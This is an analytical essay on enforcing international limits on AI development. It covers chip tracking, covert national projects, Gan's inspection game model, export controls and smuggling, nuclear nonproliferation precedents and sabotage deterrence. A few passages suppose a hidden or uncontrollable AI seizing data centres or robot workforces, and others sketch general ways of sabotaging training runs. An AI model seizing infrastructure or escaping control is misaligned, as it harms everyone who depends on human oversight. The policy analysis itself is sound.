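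Developers might also learn to spread training over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips could work together on one large run, which is one reason it recommends tracking chips instead of searching for big buildings. MIRI's draft counts chips that work on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would have to discover that the chips were working together. A customer renting chips could similarly divide a project among several cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of the companies' usage and billing records, and says the companies would probably have to share information about their customers to catch a divided project.

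By July 2026, the largest successful decentralised training run had reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the AI Futures Project's Plan A. That small scale is reassuring if only the largest models are dangerous. But if a leading model takes 10²⁷ operations to train, 0.1 percent of that is 10²⁴, the threshold at which MIRI's ban begins.

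Consumer hardware raises the same issue. Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover them or limit their use for AI. The same blog post cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. A model just above MIRI's limit would take far fewer devices. Scher and colleagues hope their research ban would slow these trends.

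They concede that their design leaves another risk. Because the chips would still exist, a government that openly broke the agreement might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If members destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version to keep the benefits of existing AI and to make an agreement easier to accept. They also warned that the technical situation could get worse if governments waited. A year later, no government had adopted the plan.

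### Surveillance and industrial secrets

The AI Futures Project's Plan A also relies on chip tracking. Critics compared it to an Orwellian dystopia and a "global panopticon", and an Astral Codex Ten post replied that governments already regulate many products this way. American factories that make addictive medicines such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that sell them, must register and accept inspections. Patients and doctors find the rules annoying, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and the country has not become a police state. The post argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because they have fewer makers and buyers. It adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration imposed identity checks on chip buyers and their customers, with little public protest.

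The post acknowledges some drawbacks of Plan A. Its guess is that chip companies would go from being about as regulated as the average company to being among the most heavily regulated in the United States. The plan would also end the training of new open-weight models after 2030 and might eventually include a tax on consumer computers.

This is a good answer to the claim that any chip register leads to tyranny, but it defends Plan A better than it defends MIRI's draft. MIRI's limits would apply to a university laboratory with seventeen chips, and its research ban would require officials to keep track of where scientists work. The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because drug laws can work even though some pills reach the black market. MIRI thinks a single escaped project could be fatal, so regulators would have a reason to keep asking for more power to prevent any leaks.

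Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the system. They mainly reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That argument will persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts that it is coming would see a definite loss of freedom set against a speculative danger. Scher and colleagues also propose limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, public reporting and shared control among countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly recommends requiring several parties to approve any use of a remote off switch.

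Companies and armed forces worry that inspectors might steal their secrets. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could examine training code and data but could not remove any storage device or data from the building, and the operator would log what they looked at. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival countries could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre to run the sensitive checks, so that neither side would see the other's data. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets.

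Most of those tools do not exist yet, so the first governments to join would have to reveal the most. Security features already built into some chips can hide data from an ordinary inspector, but the UN brief expresses doubt that they would withstand every intelligence service. MIRI's draft therefore allows less intrusive inspections at military and intelligence sites to make the agreement acceptable. This concession may be unavoidable, but it would give a government that meant to cheat good reason to do so at those sites.

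## Could a secret project outrun the inspectors?

A government that hides chips at a military site still has to build something dangerous with them before anyone finds out and responds. Its chances depend on how much computing power it can hide, how much the shortage of computing power slows the project, and how long inspectors need to expose it. Researchers published estimates of all three in 2026. The estimates rest on a good deal of guesswork, but they show which assumptions matter most.

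### How many chips could a state hide?

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. *Plan A* considers a competent Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that this effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of about 1.5 million. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, uses roughly the pessimistic end of the range, assuming that authorities trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and the cheat keeps the other 1.5 percent.

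In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, it hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median. That is a tiny part of the world's stock but about thirty thousand times what MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored sites. Running at 40 percent of full speed, the hidden chips could do 10²⁴ operations, the level at which MIRI's ban begins, in less than an hour and a half, and 10²⁷ in about two months. A compute threshold protects against a project of this size only if somebody finds the project.

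Smuggling provides a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. Smugglers have therefore probably already moved more chips than the cheating branch requires.

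Smugglers had an easier task than a covert project would. They needed to get past sellers and customs officers, whereas a government breaking an agreement would also have to keep the chips running for years while foreign inspectors looked for them. Even so, the low end of the Plan A range is fewer chips than had gone missing by the end of 2025. Tracing 98.5 percent of chips would also be a large improvement on the present. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a million chips might remain unaccounted for, which is about 5 percent of the leading AI chips, and Plan A relies on sales records and factory audits to close most of that gap.

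### Why a year's work might take a decade

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The restrictions take full effect at about the start of that year, so the leading developers stop roughly a year short of superintelligence, but the hidden Chinese project seems to need until about 2044 to reach it. One reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do one year of work.

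One of the scenario's authors answered that computing power drives progress and the project has very little of it. Another put its share at about a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. The AI Futures Project's best-guess rule of thumb is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, goes six times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If each further tenfold cut has the same effect, a project with a thirtieth of the computing power would work 6^(log₁₀ 30), or about 14, times more slowly.一 year's progress would then take 14 years, which fits the date of 2044.

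The estimate is sensitive to that rule. It uses a slowdown of 6, but its 80 percent range for the slowdown is 3.5 to 8, which gives 6 to 22 years. Hiding three times as many chips would cut the central figure from 14 years to 6. *Introducing Plan A* puts the time to a decisive advantage at "somewhere north of a decade". That fairly describes the central guess, but a much shorter time is well within the range.

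*Introducing Plan A* gives a hidden project about a 10 percent chance of reaching "top-expert-dominating AI", a system better than human scientists in every field, before 2040 without being detected. The deal itself is more likely to fail, with about a 50 percent chance that it will dissolve or badly degrade by then. The paper bases this pessimism on two precedents. The START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

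#### Leaks and theft

Several critics think the hidden project would take less than 14 years, because it could use the research that Plan A makes public. If that research supplied half of the progress the team still needed, the project would take 7 years.

According to the scenario, legal progress would come mostly from larger training runs, because regulators would be holding algorithms back. A secret team could copy an algorithm but not the data centres needed for those runs. A commenter asked what would stop the team from discovering the forbidden algorithms itself. Probably only the difficulty of the research would, since the team would have far more chips than many of the innovations in Barnett's study needed.

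Theft could shorten the project even more. In the scenario, legal AI reaches the level of top human experts in about 2035 and then pauses there. A spy who copied such a model's parameters could give the hidden project in 2035 a model it could not otherwise have built until about 2043. The stolen copy would run on hidden chips, where no inspector could see what it was working on. The AI Futures Project assumes that both countries are confident in their defences against such theft by January 2030, but lists as an open question whether anyone could know early on that those defences were good enough. It also wants better ways to limit how much a secret team could learn from a legal model's outputs.

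A far more efficient learning method would invalidate the estimate. One commenter noted that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million brain-like systems if the human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The authors again reply that such breakthroughs have been rare, and they see nothing in Plan A that would make them more likely.

#### Keeping a secret for fourteen years

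Other critics think the estimate overstates what a covert project could do. AI chips wear out, and the project could not easily replace them once auditors were watching the factories. One critic believes most of them fail after about five years. Even if just 15 percent failed each year, only about a fifth of the original chips would still work after ten years. A government could buy spares in advance, but these would come out of the limited number of chips it had managed to hide.

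A project also becomes harder to keep secret the longer it runs. Suppose inspectors, spies and whistleblowers together have a 10 percent chance of exposing it each year. It has a 53 percent chance of staying secret for 6 years and a 23 percent chance of staying secret for 14. Anything that shortens the research therefore helps the cheat finish sooner and makes exposure less likely. The authors hope that by 2040 lie detectors, and AI audits that reveal only violations, will settle whether a covert project exists. Neither technology is ready, and the AI Futures Project lists speeding up their development among the work it most wants to see.

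The authors remain very unsure about covert projects, and members of their team had different intuitions about them. They are more confident that starting the agreement early would help. If it began when AI was already doing most AI research, a covert project would have far less work left to do. One of the authors says such projects would then be "much more worrying".

### The shrinking response window

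A cheat might benefit well before it had superintelligence, by overtaking a rival that was keeping its promise to pause. The economist Li Gan models this possibility mathematically in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, two countries have stopped improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower, whose AI is less capable than the leader's, secretly resumes improving its own.

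Gan's follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. It also learns from what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction, *δ*, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, it shrinks at a rate of *a* + *δG*, so a gap that starts at *G*₀ is down to (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ* after *t* months. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

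*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*

The quantity *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Gan borrows two assumptions from the AI Futures Project, that the follower is six months behind and that it would need twelve months to catch a leader who had stopped. These imply that *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* about 0.133, so about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Without diffusion, the follower would need about 29 months to close the same gap.

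The leader has to discover the cheating and respond before the follower catches up, which gives it twelve months at the start of the pause. Those twelve months include any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

The window shrinks as the pause goes on, even though neither country's AI has improved. Gan assumes that the computing power each country owns keeps doubling every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed, and research capacity therefore doubles once a year. A follower that waits a year before cheating has twice the capacity to close the same gap. Replacing *a* with 2*a* in the formula reduces the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and after two years 4*a* reduces it to 5.1. Gan's full model, which also lets research accelerate during the catch-up, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. Inspections that take ten months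 to expose cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the agreement but too slow a year later.

### What it costs to deter a cheat

Gan next asks how good the inspections must be for both governments to prefer keeping the agreement. Gan assumes that mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. If one country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Without inspections, both countries would cheat, because each does better by advancing whether or not the other does.

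Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that inspections would produce against a cheat. The chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If inspectors expose the cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and the cheat gets only the value of a race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This rearranges to *m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is. Here *ξ* is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a twelve-month window, inspections must produce at least 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, they would take an average of 31 months to expose a cheat. This surprisingly low standard is enough because the cheat stands to lose a lot if the inspectors happen to be quick.

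Inspections also lower each country's payoff, and Gan assumes the reduction is 27 for every unit of *m*. Mutual restraint raises that payoff by 1.5 compared with a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. A shorter window requires more inspection, and the amount required reaches this limit when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, which in Gan's example happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but each government would lose more from them than it gained from the agreement.

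If inspections cost half as much, the shortest workable window falls to 3.4 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before Gan's pause ends, as scheduled, at month 36. If inspections cost twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Slow decisions also shorten the agreement. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 if a government needs one month to restart its programme, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. By comparison, the pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

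Gan finds that the window before a follower catches up is shorter when the rivals are more alike. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could start in that case at the assumed price, though one could at half that price. A follower with strong research of its own is harder to hold off than one that depends mostly on copying, which matters for the United States and China. Controls on chip exports would lengthen the window by weakening the follower's research, and better security would do so by reducing diffusion. In Gan's calculations, halving diffusion adds about three months.

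Agreements can also last longer if they include shared safety research. Gan considers a rule that the follower must do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking that it does. This makes restraint safer, and therefore more valuable to both sides, without making a breakout more valuable. In the example, reducing the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10 percent to 6.8 percent keeps cooperation going until month 25.5.

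Deterrence depends on the leader actually restarting development when it catches the follower cheating, and the leader may be unwilling to if a race is too dangerous. Gan's example gives a race a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. On the AI Futures Project's assumptions, the chance is 80 percent for a race that begins at the start of the pause. At that level, the leader would rather let the follower win than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection will deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after about six months the leader's threat to restart becomes believable. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

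This result is a problem for anyone who thinks a race would almost certainly kill everybody, because they can't credibly threaten to race. They need a different punishment, one that hurts the cheat or shuts down its project without building more dangerous AI.

### Deterrence and prevention

To deter a government from cheating, inspections only have to make it not worth the risk. In Gan's example, inspections at the minimum level have a 32 percent chance of exposing a secret project before it catches up. That is enough to deter a rational government with the values Gan assumes, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of catching up before anyone reports it.

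A government might try anyway if it underestimated the inspectors or was sure that its rival was already cheating. Gan notes that if each side expects the other to race, racing remains the best reply for both. A government's leaders might also care more about winning than the inspectors assume. If a successful breakout were worth 6.4 to them instead of 3.2, the chance of detection would have to reach 72 percent to deter them. Outsiders cannot measure that value, and a change of leadership could alter it suddenly.

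People who think a single dangerous project could be fatal will want inspections that stop an attempt whatever the cheat's motives. If they will accept at most a probability *β* that an attempted breakout succeeds, they need *m* ≥ ln(1/*β*)/*w*. With *β* at 5 percent and a twelve-month window, the minimum is ln(20)/12, or about 0.25 findings a month, so inspections would have to expose a cheat after an average of four months. The most that either government will pay for is 0.056 findings a month, or an average of 18 months.

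| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month to deter | Findings a month for 5 percent success | Most either country will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.25 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.35 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.42 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.52 | 0.056 |

Prevention at this standard therefore costs about 4.5 times the budget on the first day and more than 9 times the budget by month 24. To close the gap, inspections would have to cost less than a quarter of the assumed price at the start and about a tenth of it two years later. The governments might also be willing to pay more. For them to accept 0.25 findings a month at the original price, restraint would have to be worth about 6.7 more to them than a race, instead of 1.5. Someone who thinks a race threatens the whole human species would easily believe that, but most governments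 in 2026 do not act as if they hold that view.

These figures depend on assumed values. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and strategic control, and that the cost of monitoring is also illustrative, so the dates in the example don't forecast how long a real treaty would last. The gap between deterrence and prevention is more robust. With these payoffs, a 5 percent success rate needs about eight times as many findings as deterrence does, however long the window is. A more tempting breakout would narrow the gap, but only by making deterrence harder.

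A successful breakout in this model means only that the follower has passed the level at which the leader stopped, which is far short of superintelligence. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out all 36 months. But once it is ahead, it has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. When the leader restarts on schedule, it regains first place and reaches top-expert-dominating AI at month 39.6. The 68 percent is therefore the chance of a temporary lead, which is dangerous if the follower can use it at once, for example in a war, but much less so if the winner is whoever builds the strongest system first.

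The punishment for cheating, which is to restart the race, also endangers everyone else. Gan assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if one country races alone and 40 percent if both do, so catching the cheat in time doubles the risk. Inspectors can give governments time to act, but whether the world ends up safer depends on whether governments have and use a better response than racing, such as closing the project by force.

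### More monitored chips, or fewer?

In Gan's model, an agreement lasts longer when computing power grows more slowly. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation in the example would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If it stopped growing, the window would not shrink. Fewer chips would probably also make inspection cheaper, since there would be fewer sites to visit.

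The cheat Gan describes, however, can draw on all of its country's growing stock of chips, most of which inspectors would already be monitoring. The hidden project in Plan A has a fixed stock that slowly wears out, so growth in the world's monitored chips does not directly shorten the window in that case.

Better algorithms would help either kind of cheat, and Gan's clock does not include any that arrive from outside during the pause. A rough way to include them is to count every efficiency gain as extra computing power. Suppose the number of chips is frozen but efficiency triples each year. Research capacity then grows by a factor of the square root of 3 each year, and the simple formula gives a window of 8.9 months after one year and 6.3 after two. If the number of chips also keeps doubling every six months, the window falls to 5.7 months after one year and 2.1 after two. A hardware freeze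 would therefore make the window shrink considerably more slowly, but it would stop shrinking only if research stopped too.

Plan A instead lets the world's monitored computing power grow, which makes a hidden stock of chips less important. If a secret project has 500,000 chips and the monitored stock grows tenfold from 200 million, the project's chips fall from 0.25 percent to 0.025 percent of the monitored stock. The legal side would have far more AI labour for defence and for finding the project.

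If the agreement failed, governments could quickly switch all those chips to the forbidden research, which is why Tom Davidson calls them "dry tinder". This objection is serious because the AI Futures Project itself estimates about an even chance that the deal will dissolve or badly degrade before 2040. It proposes putting each side's newest data centres where the other side could destroy them. It also accepts that limiting computing power instead of algorithms would avoid the problem and be easier to enforce.

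Shrinking the stock of chips would make hidden ones more valuable, which one of the authors saw as the drawback of dismantling the chip factories. The critic who proposed dismantling them replied that a cheat could do little with its lead. A clever AI in a bunker would need factories, robots and more chips to become powerful, and in a world with few of those, people would notice it building them. Under Plan A, the same AI might take over some of the huge data centres and robot workforces that already existed. This is a good reply unless the AI can do its damage without heavy industry, for example with a virus or a cyberattack.

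The choice between the two approaches depends on whether a hidden AI is dangerous only if it is stronger than every other system. If so, a large and well-defended legal AI sector offers protection. If Byrnes is right that an absolute level of skill is enough to make it dangerous, the secret project's share of the world's chips is irrelevant, because five hundred thousand chips can train the same system whether the rest of the world has one million or two billion.

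On that second view, governments should count the chips and cap their number as early as possible. A cheat who hides 1 percent of the world's stock gets 200,000 H100-equivalents if the total is 20 million, but 2 million if the total is 200 million. By the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, a project with ten times the computing power would do its research about six times faster.

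## Can a state that refuses to join be stopped by ordinary means?

A state that never signs the agreement is not subject to its inspections, so it can build its data centres openly. Other governments must then decide how to respond. They have faced this decision over nuclear weapons since the 1940s and, in a milder form, over AI chips since 2022.

### Withholding chips and the machines that make them

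The few countries that can make advanced AI chips can withhold them from another state without force if they agree not to sell. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then loosened them in December 2025 by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 under license. The Chinese government was slow to accept the offer because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that by April 2026 China had bought none of the newly permitted chips.

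Smugglers have partly undone US export controls on AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips they brought into China rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. In the largest alleged scheme, employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that redirected it to China. Most such allegations have not yet been proved in court, but trade statistics also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Lohn thinks the American agency that enforces the controls is underfunded. In October 2026, US officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

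A buyer can also rent chips abroad. For four years the controls generally allowed Chinese companies to use American chips in other countries over the internet. Even the Chinese military looked for chips to rent. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found a 2024 request for supercomputer time that specified Nvidia chips. Another request, from a military laboratory in 2025, was for sixteen H100s, the number that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply data centres that give Chinese-owned companies "significant" computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau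 sees a high risk of diversion.

China is replacing the chips it cannot buy. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese makers had 41 percent, according to congressional testimony by Chan (2026). Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, and a smaller company, Cambricon, planned 500,000. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would equal between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's next model, due in 2027, will still trail Nvidia's best, as The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

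The ban on chip-making machines probably does more lasting damage than the ban on chips. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, so they have to make several passes with older machines. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is years away. Chan also thinks the controls may speed up China's chip industry in the long run, because they led the government to build a supply chain that foreigners can't cut off.

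All this has left China with perhaps 2.7 or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, according to two calculations in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Yet by Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Figures from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, are similar. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. These comparisons cover released models, so the gap to the best unreleased American systems is presumably larger.

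Other measures of the gap vary widely. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. But Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The difficulty of the test explains much of the difference, because easier tests can hide the gap. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a set of hard science questions, nearly the same as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but on building working attacks from software flaws it scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent.

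It is unclear how much of the seven-month gap the controls caused, because Chinese companies also have less money. By the formula used earlier, companies with a tenth of their American rivals' computing power and equally good methods would be two years behind if efficiency improved threefold a year and one year behind if it improved tenfold. The actual gap is smaller, probably because Chinese companies smuggle and rent chips, work hard on efficiency and train on American models' outputs. Four years of controls have therefore probably delayed a rich country with its own factories by a matter of months. A coalition that included China could delay almost anyone else for much longer, since every maker of advanced AI chips would be on its side.

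### Sanctions and inducements

About thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, and ten have built them. The table lists the cases where other governments tried hardest to stop a state from building them. It also includes Israel, which other governments did not try very hard to stop.

| State | What others did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The United States threatened the alliance, 1975–76 | Gave up its plan to buy a plutonium plant |
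| Taiwan | The United States applied pressure in 1976–77 and 1988 | Stopped both times |
| Israel | American officials asked questions and visited in the 1960s | Had weapons by about 1967, undeclared |
| India | Suppliers restricted nuclear trade after its 1974 test | Tested again in 1998 |
| Pakistan | The United States imposed sanctions, then waived them in the 1980s | Tested in 1998 |
| South Africa | Many states imposed sanctions; both superpowers objected to a planned test in 1977 | Built six bombs, then dismantled them by 1991 |
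| Iraq | Israel bombed a reactor in 1981; war and inspections followed from 1991 | No bomb |
| Libya | Sanctions, seizure of a cargo and negotiations | Gave up its programme in 2003 |
| North Korea | A deal in 1994, then sanctions | Tested in 2006 |
| Syria | Israel bombed a reactor in 2007 | Did not rebuild it |
| Iran | Sanctions, sabotage, a deal in 2015, strikes in 2025 and war in 2026 | No known test |

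Sanctions look weak in the best-known nuclear cases. North Korea tested five more bombs after the UN first punished it in 2006. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000 between 2006 and 2013, while sanctions grew steadily harsher. But the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that these failures are misleading. Since the late 1970s, states that depend on the United States have known that it would punish a weapons programme, so most have not started one. The states that did start one had little to lose, so sanctions failed against them.

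If Miller is right, a coalition should announce its sanctions before any state starts a project. The threat would be severe because almost every country trades heavily with the United States or China. Once a project is under way, sanctions may be too slow, since a large training run takes months and Iran took about seven years to accept serious limits on its nuclear program.

Sanctions would also not necessarily make a project unaffordable. Smugglers probably took chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. One percent of those would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices, or up to twice that on the black market, and could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. By comparison, the FBI says North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange in February 2025.

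Inducements have sometimes worked better. Under the 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran cut its centrifuges by about two thirds, and the time it would need to make enough uranium for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, even though inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

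States that disarmed have also fared badly enough to discourage others. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 and died in 2011 during an uprising that NATO aircraft supported. Ukraine returned the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for assurances about its borders, which Russia violated in 2014 and 2022. A coalition that wanted a state to give up AI development would have to make promises that outlast a change of government, and the record of the past thirty years makes such promises harder to believe.

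An AI agreement could, however, offer states a new reason to join. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A poor country with no chips of its own could immediately get medical and engineering help from existing models over the internet. That would satisfy a government that wanted AI for its economy, but one that wanted military superiority or didn't trust the supplier would still have a reason to build its own.

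### Sabotage and strikes

Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed while operators' screens showed normal readings. American officials reportedly thought that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found little sign of such a delay in the inspectors' records, which show Iran replacing the broken machines and producing more enriched uranium than before.

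Some parts of an AI project would be harder to sabotage than centrifuges. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a crash sets them back by hours and deleting a file may do no harm. Burning out chips or power transformers does longer-lasting damage, particularly if the owner can't buy replacements. Subtly corrupting the training might be most effective, because the developers would not know which results to trust, but it requires deep access to the project.

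Air strikes are the most severe measure, short of invasion, that states have used against nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished reactor near Baghdad that France had sold to Iraq. Israel's government called the strike a success, and Iraq never got a bomb. But *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), a study by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer that draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material and was under inspection. It also finds that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm programme before the attack, and that afterwards Saddam Hussein began a large secret one based on enriching uranium. Inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

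Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann surveyed attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War in *Attacking the Atom* (2011). They found that some attacks had delayed the target's programme, but that success depended on conditions unlikely to hold against a state such as Iran, which had dispersed and buried its plants. The clearest success was the attack on Syria, which had one reactor and could not easily replace it. Civil war broke out there four years later.

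The strikes on Iran fit this pattern. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American bombers hit three of the main nuclear sites. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran then restricted inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. It is too early to judge what that war did to the nuclear programme.

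Force has therefore usually delayed a determined state by months or a few years, and has tended to make it more secretive. Iraq was the only determined state that force stopped for much longer, and stopping it took defeat in a war, years of intrusive inspections and crippling sanctions.

### How AI differs from the bomb

The number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas a basic bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1945. Suppose a coalition destroys a holdout's 6,600 H100s just before they can produce a dangerous system, and the holdout spends two years smuggling in more. If efficiency improves threefold each year, it now needs only about 730. After another strike and another two years, it needs about 80, which is fewer than inspectors can reliably find, so a third strike may have no visible target. If a research ban held the improvement to 1.3-fold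 a year, the holdout would still need about 3,900 chips after the first two years, and strikes could remain useful for a decade or more.

Software can also survive the destruction of the building it runs in, because an AI developer can keep a copy of its model's parameters in another country and continue as soon as it finds somewhere to run them. After the strike on Osirak, Iraq had to start almost from nothing with a different method. An AI developer can also begin with an open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.2 and rent chips over the internet, whereas a government cannot rent a uranium plant that way.

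An AI programme is in some ways easier to stop than a nuclear one. Uranium is fairly common and many countries can build a centrifuge, but only a few factories can make leading AI chips. A large data centre is easier to damage than a tunnel under a mountain, because it needs constant power and cooling and is usually an ordinary building above ground. North Korea's nuclear programme survived for decades with few imports, but an AI programme slowly loses its chips if it can't replace those that fail.

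The most important difference may be what happens if enforcement fails. After the enforcers failed to keep North Korea from getting the bomb, they could fall back on deterring it from using the bomb. If a holdout builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, the enforcers may have no one to deter.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter states from building superintelligence. They argue that no state can safely let a rival build it first, because the rival may use it to dominate everyone else, or may lose control of it, in which case everyone may die. The threatened state would therefore interfere, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and moving to open attacks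 on data centres if necessary. The rival would expect this and not try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think that something like it already exists.

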